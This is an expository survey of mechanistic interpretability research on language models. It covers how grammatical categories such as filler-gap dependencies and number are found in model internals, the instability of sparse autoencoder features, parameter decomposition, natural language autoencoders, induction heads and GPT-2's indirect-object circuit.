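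The choice of level also affected where the mechanism appeared to be. When Kumon and Yanaka searched for a direction in the combined output of a layer's heads, they got low scores in the early and middle layers, so relying on those scores would have meant placing more of the mechanism in later layers. Scores from searching within individual heads agreed better with the results of replacing outputs.

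To see what the three heads do in other sentences, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, the collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Amplifying the heads improved or maintained accuracy on filler-gap pairs. These included gaps in subject position and after prepositions, which the original templates did not contain, so the heads weren't tied to one kind of gap.

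The three heads weren't specific to gaps either, since amplifying them also improved subject-verb agreement when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical dependencies more generally. Similarly, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025) found that large language models use the same units for different types of agreement. But in Yao and colleagues' circuit, also in Pythia-1B, the head that carries number is in layer 13 and isn't one of the three, so agreement and filler-gap dependencies may share only some components.

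Amplifying the heads had no noticeable effect on "islands", which are phrases that a filler can't come out of. For example, English speakers reject "What did the man who bought leave?" because "what" would have to come from inside a relative clause. Linguists consider these restrictions among the central facts about filler-gap dependencies. The three heads thus seem to miss part of what the category covers, though they also do something beyond it.

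Frequency also mattered during training. By step 4,000 of 143,000, embedded questions had roughly reached their final scores in the residual stream. Pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer, eventually developed the same mechanism, but their scores were still below their final level at step 10,000.

### Filler-gap dependencies with less text

The Pythia models were trained on far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the search on a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker hears by the age of 12. The text came from child-directed speech, conversation, subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. They compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from it.

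After the full 100 million words of training, directions learned from questions scored 10.6 on new questions and 6.2 on topicalisations. Directions learned from topicalisations scored 9.8 on new topicalisations and 7.8 on questions. All four effects are large, but Desai and Nair conclude that the model learns representations specific to items and constructions rather than a single general one. Boguraev and colleagues saw a similar pattern of strong but incomplete transfer and emphasised what the constructions share.

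The results fit both descriptions. A learned direction could combine something common to all gaps with something specific to questions, in which case it would transfer partially. Some of the loss in transfer may also come from punctuation, which Desai and Nair acknowledge as a possible confound. A direction learned from questions has to make a question mark more likely, while a topicalisation ends in a full stop.

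The result also complicates the idea that models learn rare constructions with help from common ones. Desai and Nair expected better transfer from questions to topicalisation than in the other direction, but found the reverse. This difference disappeared with further training. The effects also appeared slowly, with scores of about 3 after 10 million words and above 8 only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months.

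### Contexts that allow "any"

Negative polarity items are words, such as "any", that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No student liked any" can begin a normal English sentence, whereas "The student liked any" sounds wrong. Negation, questions, conditionals, superlatives and "only" all allow such words. Linguists once hoped to explain all these contexts by a single logical property: they allow inferences from a general term to a more specific one, as "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples". Some of the contexts, such as questions, lack this property, so later theories distinguish several kinds.

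Kumon and Yanaka applied the same method to eight contexts of this type and found no shared mechanism for "negative polarity", although the model can use "any" in all eight. Different heads and feed-forward layers mattered in different contexts. With "no", for example, the information moved to the end of the sentence in earlier layers than in other contexts.

This negative result makes the positive one for gaps more convincing, since the method evidently doesn't find sharing in every group linguists have proposed. The negative result doesn't refute the unified theory as an account of English, and it needn't apply to every network. Jumelet and colleagues (2021) reported that an LSTM handled these contexts uniformly, although they used a different method, probing, as well as a different network.

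### Grammar across languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a direction for plural subjects in English and used it to change Spanish verbs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that models can encode grammatical concepts such as number and gender along the same directions in typologically diverse languages, even if most of the training text is English. These languages differ in grammatical structure, for instance in word order or in how they mark a subject.

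In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) group Brinkmann and colleagues' study with work based on sparse autoencoders and related methods. They object that these methods also find interpretable features in untrained models and give different results from one training run to the next. They use distributed alignment search instead, though Kumon and Yanaka showed that it has problems too.

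Their experiment covers fifteen languages and four models with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. It has three tasks:

- Number agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is".
- The gender of a pronoun, as in "Mary lied because she".
- A missing object, as in "I know what she saw".

Not every language could be used in every task (Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number), but seven European languages appear in all three. For each task, Boguraev and colleagues found a direction in one language and tested it on 100 new sentence pairs in each of the others.

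The directions transferred between languages in all four models, at every tested position. The effects were significantly larger than on control sentences that paired the right context with unrelated endings such as "dog" and "run". They were also larger than when a direction for one task was applied to another, so the direction for number isn't just a general-purpose way to change the next word. Another control, with new grammatical endings, gave similar results for number and gaps, which reduces the concern about overfitting.

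The evidence for the category "subject" is weaker than the evidence for "number". The subject is always the first noun in the agreement sentences, so they can't show whether the model is tracking subjects or first nouns. The pronoun sentences have a similar problem. "James lied because she told him to" is grammatical, so the model's choice of "he" after "James lied because" reflects a strong expectation about who will be mentioned next as much as a rule of grammar.

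Transfer was also stronger between languages with more similar grammars, at all nine positions in the three tasks. Membership of the same language family predicted transfer less consistently. Grammatically similar languages also tend to share more tokens and more related words, so Boguraev and colleagues couldn't tell which kind of similarity was responsible. Shared spelling can't fully explain the transfer, because it exceeded the controls even between languages written in different scripts.

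The amount of training text influenced transfer less than they expected. They compared the two in mGPT, the only one of the four models with open training data. They found "hubs", languages that both gave and received a lot of transfer, rather than well-represented languages that lent their mechanisms to the others. Hubs tended to be languages whose grammar resembled that of many others. The correlation between being a hub and having such a grammar was 0.59 for number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for gaps. But each figure is based on only 7 to 13 languages, and for gender the amount of training text was also strongly correlated with being a hub, at 0.72.

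The models' mechanisms for number work in languages other than English, but not equally well in all of them, so they only partly match the linguist's category of number. How well they work varies with the typological similarity between languages, which is also a concept from linguistics.

### Phenomena, languages and models

Most of the evidence comes from English and from BERT and its variants. Graichen and colleagues collected articles up to July 2025 and found that 91 per cent tested English and 69 per cent tested no other language. BERT accounted for 30 per cent of more than 3,000 individual results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58 per cent. BERT fills in gaps in a text using the words on both sides, so findings about it may not apply to models that predict the next word.

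Researchers have mostly studied agreement, parts of speech, word order and sentence structure. They have done far less work on filler-gap dependencies, negation, binding (which governs whom "himself" can refer to) and other phenomena that involve meaning. Models also tend to do worse on this second group. On BLiMP, the median accuracy across models was over 85 per cent for every type of agreement, but below 75 per cent for binding, islands and negative polarity items.

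The July 2026 survey lists sets of minimal pairs for languages other than English, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Turkish, Urdu and Irish. One collection covers 101 languages but has only 2 types of contrast, compared with 67 in the English BLiMP. According to the survey, much of the causal work also depends on simple templates, which may make the mechanisms look more important than they are in ordinary text. Model size is another limit, since the largest model in any of the intervention studies on gaps, polarity items and multilingual transfer described here has 12 billion parameters.

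The survey takes what it calls an intermediate view, that models reuse some mechanisms across grammatical tasks, but these mechanisms are distributed, depend on frequency and are only partly understood. The work on gaps mostly supports this view. The role of frequency is the least certain part, given Desai and Nair's reversed result and the weak effect of training text across languages.

### Categories chosen in advance

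Every experiment in this section started from an existing linguistic category. Graichen and colleagues report that 85 per cent of 147 studies using probes recovered the syntactic information they sought, and that 79 per cent of 140 studies of internal mechanisms found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. These figures are weak evidence of how well human categories fit, partly because journals and conferences prefer positive results. Probes also succeeded about equally often across grammatical phenomena, even though models handle some much better than others. This is another reason not to treat a probe's success as evidence that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

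The intervention studies depend less on the initial choice of category, because their results could contradict it and sometimes did. Negative polarity items did not share a mechanism, gaps depended on animacy, and heads found with filler-gap sentences also helped with agreement. Researchers can therefore discover that a category is too broad or too narrow for a model.

But the corrections also came from linguistics. Boguraev and colleagues could discover the effect of animacy only because they had built animacy into their templates. If the model also distinguished gaps by a property that has no name, that property would have varied at random across their sentences and shown up only as noise. The same problem arises with categories that one language has and another lacks. English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual for exactly two. Boguraev and colleagues point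 out that an English direction for number might therefore transfer badly to Arabic, but their method would show only the poor transfer, not the dual itself.

Replacing the output of one head at a time makes fewer assumptions, because the researcher doesn't have to say in advance which constructions belong together. One could do this for all 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP and group the types by which heads matter for them. If the same heads matter for constructions that textbooks treat separately, as the three heads in Pythia-1B seem to for gaps and agreement, the groups would suggest a classification that comes from the model, although it would cover only contrasts that linguists had thought to write down.

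## Are a model's own components well-defined units?

A researcher who looks for "plural" inside a model brings the category from outside, whereas the neurons, heads and weights are in the model's file whether or not anyone studies them. An explanation in terms of components is still not necessarily neutral. The architecture defines what counts as a neuron or a head, but not whether each one does a single job, and the features that many researchers now prefer to neurons don't appear in the file at all.

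### Three properties in two neurons

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers first hoped to understand networks one neuron or attention head at a time. This failed because a neuron can be polysemantic, which means it responds to several unrelated things and so has no single meaning.

The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a model has to register whether a text is in French, whether it contains computer code and whether it is a recipe, but has only two neurons for the job. It can give each property a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

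$$\text{French}=(0.87,\ 0.5)\qquad \text{code}=(-0.87,\ 0.5)\qquad \text{recipe}=(0,\ -1)$$

A French text then sets the neurons to 0.87 and 0.5. A later layer can check for a property by multiplying these values by the two numbers in the property's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for French and −0.5 for both code and recipe. If the layer sets negative results to zero, it correctly gets 1 for French and 0 for the other two.

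The arrangement fails when properties occur together. A French text with code in it gives (0, 1), from which the layer reads French and code at half strength each. If the text is also a recipe, the three directions cancel out and the layer reads none of the properties. But such overlaps can be rare. If each property occurred independently in one text out of a hundred, only about 1 per cent of the texts with any of the properties would have more than one. A model that stores rare properties this way can represent many more of them with only a small loss of accuracy.

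Neither neuron stands for French. The second is polysemantic because it has the value 0.5 for both French and code. Someone who searches old novels for the passages that activate it most will find French dialogue and call it a French neuron, while someone who searches a programming forum will call it a code neuron. Each description would be true of the texts searched but not of the neuron in general. Superposition could therefore explain why the BERT neuron that Hendrycks and Hiscott mention seemed to change meaning with the dataset.

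### Learning a list of features

If properties are directions that cut across neurons, researchers have to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up to rebuild the vector:

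$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that removes negative values. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the error of the copy. The second, $S(f)$, grows as more features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder should give up to use fewer features. TopK, a common variant, keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with lists of between 768 and 98,304 features, of which only about 35 to 44 were active at a time on average. In the two-neuron example, a list of three features would recover French, code and recipe.

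Meaning plays no part in this objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could understand any of the features. Although the researcher never tells the autoencoder to look for French, its neutrality is limited because she chooses the length of the list, the penalty and the random numbers that training starts from.

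### The list changes while the model stays the same

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They compared features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest match among the 768 features of the smallest autoencoder scored only about 0.3. Adding such unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder tended to make its reconstructions of GPT-2's activations more accurate, so its original set of features was incomplete.

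Longer lists have the opposite problem. Imagine a network that registers three colours and three shapes. A list of six features, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A list of nine can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square needs only one. Because the training objective penalises every active feature, it favours the list of nine even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

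Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 feature directions of one autoencoder and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild them from 2,304 simpler ones. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words beginning with a capital E. They then showed a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick out the feature from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the second autoencoder captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so the simpler directions don't fully reconstruct them. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose how many features an autoencoder has to suit their task.

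The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders from different random starting points on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same texts in the same order and 32,768 features each. They paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, 42 per cent of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine training runs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight.

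At least some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could usually predict which texts would activate it. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had an alignment of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. The model under study was the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the autoencoders.

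Features are more stable under some conditions. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with shorter lists, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and estimated that a feature reappeared about 75 per cent of the time on average. They used a looser matching rule and a shorter list than Paulo and Belrose did for Llama, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Most features fell into two groups, a large one that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller one that almost never did.

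The features that recurred across runs also mattered most to the model's predictions. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features' directions lay in a lower-dimensional subspace that was largely the same from run to run. Each autoencoder seems to have used a different set of axes for that subspace, so the whole subspace would be a better unit than any single feature in it.

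The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent. Labels for stable features also referred more often to syntactic roles and constructions. The stable features, which have the best claim to belong to the model, were thus more often describable in linguistic terms. But a language model wrote the labels, and such terms may simply be easier for it to apply.

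### Turning a feature up

A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, so it doesn't describe the feature's effect on the output. Researchers can test that effect by steering, which means fixing the feature at a high value and reading what the model writes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk" before the change and "Walk across the bridge" after it.

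Ronge and colleagues say that a feature represents a concept only if it both responds to the concept in the input and controls it in the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, they reproduced both basic results, finding features and steering the model with them. But steering was fragile, depending on the layer, the context and how much they amplified the feature, and they had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. This shows that one successful demonstration is weak evidence of how a feature behaves elsewhere, but not that Anthropic's demonstrations were wrong, since the researchers couldn't examine Claude itself.

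### Are features what the model computes with?

Even a stable list of features might not contain a network's basic operations. Interpretability researchers themselves have made two arguments for this.

The first is that a network can compute with variables that have no meaning in terms of its input, or its behaviour can reflect knowledge that it never stores as a feature. A program that repeats a step five times keeps count in a variable. The count matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input text, so it would be hard to identify by looking only at the texts that raise it. In other cases there may be no variable to find. When AlphaZero ranks a move highest because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, the program stores the ranking but may not store the reason anywhere. Knowledge of this kind consists in how the whole system tends to behave.

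The reply is that many properties evidently are stored as directions, and that researchers can use those without assuming that everything is. One such feature may be enough to show that a model has a dangerous tendency. But researchers could guarantee safety by checking every feature only if they had a complete list and the network stored all its information as directions.

The second argument is that several descriptions can fit the same computation equally well. If a network sorts pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, we can say that it detects colour and shape, that it has one feature for each of the four kinds of object, or that it memorises every picture. An autoencoder might move from the first description to the last as its list of features grows. Researchers' strongest claims to have found a network's real operations concern tiny networks trained on arithmetic,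 and they have had to revise even those. In a network that adds numbers the way hours add up on a clock, they first explained one layer as multiplying waves, then as approximating squares, and finally as approximating an integral.

Those who make this argument still think features can be useful. Software testers divide a program's inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and check a few from each. If a network treats all blue eggs alike, a researcher can use four features to divide its inputs in the same way, whatever variables the network uses. This is a good defence of features as tools, but it makes the right list of features depend on what the researcher wants to test.

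### Splitting the weights

Activations are what a network computes, but the weights do the computing, so some researchers try to split the weights into parts instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) starts from the requirement that the parts must add up to the original weights:

$$\theta=\sum_{c} P_c$$

Requiring the parts to add up to the original weights excludes very little, because weights cut up at random would also meet that requirement. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore also requires that the parts be simple and that the network need as few of them as possible for any given input.

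Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have applied a method of this type to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

For an activation $h$, a subcomponent outputs $u_c$ scaled by the dot product of $h$ and $v_c$. If $h$ is perpendicular to $v_c$, the output is zero and the subcomponent could be deleted for this input. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

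During training, the method looks for subcomponents of which only a few matter on any input. To check that the rest don't matter, it removes them fully or partly and searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because two subcomponents with equal and opposite effects could be deleted together without changing the output, even though deleting either one alone would change it substantially.

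Bushnaq and colleagues report that their subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as the units of competing methods, and less prone to splitting into finer ones. They also used the subcomponents to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. In attention layers, the subcomponents typically span several heads, which challenges the view that heads are natural units. So far the evidence comes from one very small model. If the finding about heads holds in larger models, a label such as "head 7 in layer 13" identifies a location that contains parts of several mechanisms.

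The method also assumes that a network uses different parts for different inputs, and that a good part is a simple one. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one would first have to accept that a realistic network has "ground truth" mechanisms at all. They return to human vocabulary when they describe the results. One subcomponent is active on some forms of the verb "to be", and it works with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. They present this as part of how the model makes a grammatical distinction between existential and expletive constructions (roughly, "there is a cat" and "it is raining").

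### Models built to have readable parts

Researchers can train a network to have well-defined units instead of searching for them in a finished network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers whose training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could perform them were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" transformers that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the rest of the network wasn't performing the same task in parallel.

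*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained one at a time. This wasn't true of the dense comparison models, which included Pythia-70M.

The claim that components are well-defined units comes closest to being true in these networks, but only because their designers trained them to make it true. We can learn little from them about models already in use, which were trained without this constraint. Researchers could link the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. An explanation of the sparse model would then apply to the dense one only as far as the translation is accurate.

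### Labels and scores

Millions of features are too many for people to interpret by hand. Ronge and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to use a language model. The model is given texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activation.

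A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show whether the description captures what the feature does or only something that tends to occur with it, and Šekrst and Geld note that a label of the second kind may fail when the data change. Scoring also favours features that fit existing words, so comparing two methods by their share of features with good descriptions favours the one whose units are closer to human categories, although neither method started from such categories. A feature like the loop counter would score low however important it was.

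### Translating activations into English

Natural language autoencoders go further and replace the list of features with sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They make two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word's vector would normally go and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Both learn to minimise the error

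$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],\qquad z\sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. On three Claude models, the texts carried enough information to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

No one specifies what the verbalizer should write about, but its English comes from earlier training, not from the activations. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer to produce summaries of the preceding text, using examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalized it for drifting too far from that style. In some early runs without this preparation, the texts became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The reconstructor apparently doesn't need human language, which is used so that people can read the texts.

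Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. A passport number identifies a person without describing them, and a false description could also identify someone if it were distinctive enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but he took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

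There is evidence on the other side. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information lay in the texts' meaning rather than in a hidden code. They also used the texts to change behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they rewrote the text for that moment to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The verse changed accordingly about half the time. Deleting a true claim from a text also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though not reliably enough to check individual claims.

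False claims were common, and longer training didn't make them rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a specific source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the output for its themes and confirming anything important by another method.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether better reconstruction brings better descriptions. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model did better with almost every wording of the question when it saw descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it saw the text. So the descriptions brought out information that the model had but didn't use when asked directly. After the first 100 rounds of training, however,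 the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and about the methods behind answers to mathematical problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is what we would expect if Šekrst and Geld are right that the objective rewards identification.

Bazzani and Mossing then had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes claims about what the model is doing with the text.

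### What the method adds

We can estimate how much of a unit comes from the method by changing the method and keeping the model fixed. If a feature disappears when the autoencoder is retrained with a new random seed or room for more features, the model alone can't have determined it. More than half of the features in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia autoencoders disappear with a new seed, while the stable ones that Gerasimov and colleagues found recur. Recurrence doesn't prove that the model determined a feature, since it might recur only because every autoencoder is built on the same assumptions. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that look meaningful.

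By this standard, human categories don't start at a disadvantage. An autoencoder feature that someone has labelled "plural nouns" and a direction for plural subjects from distributed alignment search are both directions in activation space, and an algorithm found each by optimising an objective that a researcher wrote. The search's objective included the category "plural", whereas the autoencoder's included sparsity and someone added the label afterwards. The autoencoder has the advantage that it could have found a property nobody had thought to name. But only a causal intervention can show whether the model uses either direction to choose its verbs.

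## What have studies that began from components discovered?

Researchers can trace how parts of a model work together without first settling which parts make the best units. Barez and colleagues list studies of induction heads, a circuit for sentences about two people, and arithmetic in toy models among the work that extended circuit research from image models to language models. Most of the original results, from 2021 to 2023, came from models that are tiny by today's standards. Later studies have confirmed some of the claims and narrowed others.

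### Induction heads

Given "A B A B A", a language model will usually predict "B". In 2021, researchers found that two attention heads together produce this prediction in a very small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

The first head is in the earlier layer. At each token, it attends to the previous token and copies information about it. Position 2 then holds "B, preceded by A", position 3 holds "A, preceded by B", and position 4 holds "B, preceded by A". The second head is called the induction head. At position 5, where the current token is A, it attends to the positions marked "preceded by A", which are 2 and 4, and copies the token there. That token is B both times, so the logit of B rises. At position 4, where the current token is B, the same head attends to position 3, which is marked "preceded by B", and raises the logit of A.

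The induction head needs the marks that the first head leaves, so a model with a single layer can't work this way. The meaning of the tokens doesn't matter. The two heads can complete "Marie" with "Curie" if the name appeared earlier in the text, and they can also repeat a string of random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use this fact to detect induction heads. They give the model 50 random tokens $r_1,\dots,r_{50}$ followed by the same 50 again, and score each head by

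$$S=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i\to r_{i+1})$$

Here $r'_i$ is the second occurrence of token $i$, and $a$ is the share of the head's attention from $r'_i$ that goes to the token that followed the first occurrence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models, whereas a random head would score about 0.01.

Researchers discovered induction heads by studying the network, not from a theory of language or mind. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain the name as an analogy with inductive reasoning, in which one expects B to follow A because it did before. Other researchers later compared the heads with human episodic memory. Describing what the heads do requires the concepts "previous", "same" and "copy", but no grammatical category.

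### What induction heads are for

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read so far. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In transformers with more than one layer, it improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

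Many researchers use "in-context learning" for a different ability, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using ten examples per prompt. They found that it depended mainly on other heads, called function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find these heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

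Some heads score high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so the researchers removed heads of one type while sparing the top heads of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank as models grew. The human term "in-context learning" had covered two abilities that depend on different heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms the split and finds that removing induction heads does more damage at later positions in the text.

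Induction heads still matter a great deal for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token of a synthetic sequence no better than chance after losing their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but better than chance. The heads also don't work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the feed-forward part of the top induction head's layer hurt copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more.

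The words "same" and "copy" are also too simple to describe a model that copies meanings. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz mention a recent distinction between token induction heads and concept induction heads. Copying the token isn't enough in translation, for example, because the matching word is in another language. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", but adds that one can think of their output as function vectors. So researchers can describe similar heads as handling symbols or as encoding a task, and the evidence so far fits both.

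### Mary, John and the drink

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to one in favour of the correct name.

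Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. At each step they replaced a head's output with what it produces for a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the route to the component they were studying. They included the head in the circuit if this sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary". The resulting circuit had 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

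| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark "went" as the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | At the final "to", stop the name movers from attending to "John" |
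| Name movers | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are out of action |

In human terms, the circuit finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. In the second step, the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The position signal has the larger effect, so much of what is described as discarding the repeated name is avoiding a position in the sentence, such as the fourth word.

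When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads unexpectedly took over. This test alone would have made the name movers seem nearly useless. What a head does can therefore depend on which other heads are working.

Some of this apparent repair may have a simpler explanation. McDougall and colleagues identified one of the negative name movers as a head that suppresses copying. Such a head would have less to suppress once the name movers were gone, so "Mary" would lose less than expected even if no other head copied more. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "semblance of self-repair", studies the same circuit by changing the output of two name movers at seven strengths instead of simply removing them.

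Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. When they replaced the output of every other head with that head's average, the logit difference was still about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the original. This measure is called faithfulness. But a smaller circuit, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, so high faithfulness can't show that a circuit is complete. For a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. These were similar for most sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, almost the whole effect, so the circuit evidently leaves out something important.

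### "Name" and "duplicate" instead of "indirect object"

The three-step description led to a new prediction. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 then preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent. When the added sentence was about John instead, the model made no more mistakes than usual.

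Grammar alone wouldn't have suggested this test. Linguists do have a rule that fits the original sentence, which is that a name normally can't refer to the same person as the subject of its own clause. This rules out "John gave a drink to John" if there is only one John. But the rule concerns where the names stand in the structure of the clause, so an earlier sentence about Mary doesn't affect it. The term "indirect object" describes the task, but explaining how GPT-2 does it requires the concepts "name" and "duplicate". Even "name" may be too narrow, because the sentences used to find the circuit always had names in these places and so didn't test whether the name movers also copy other words.

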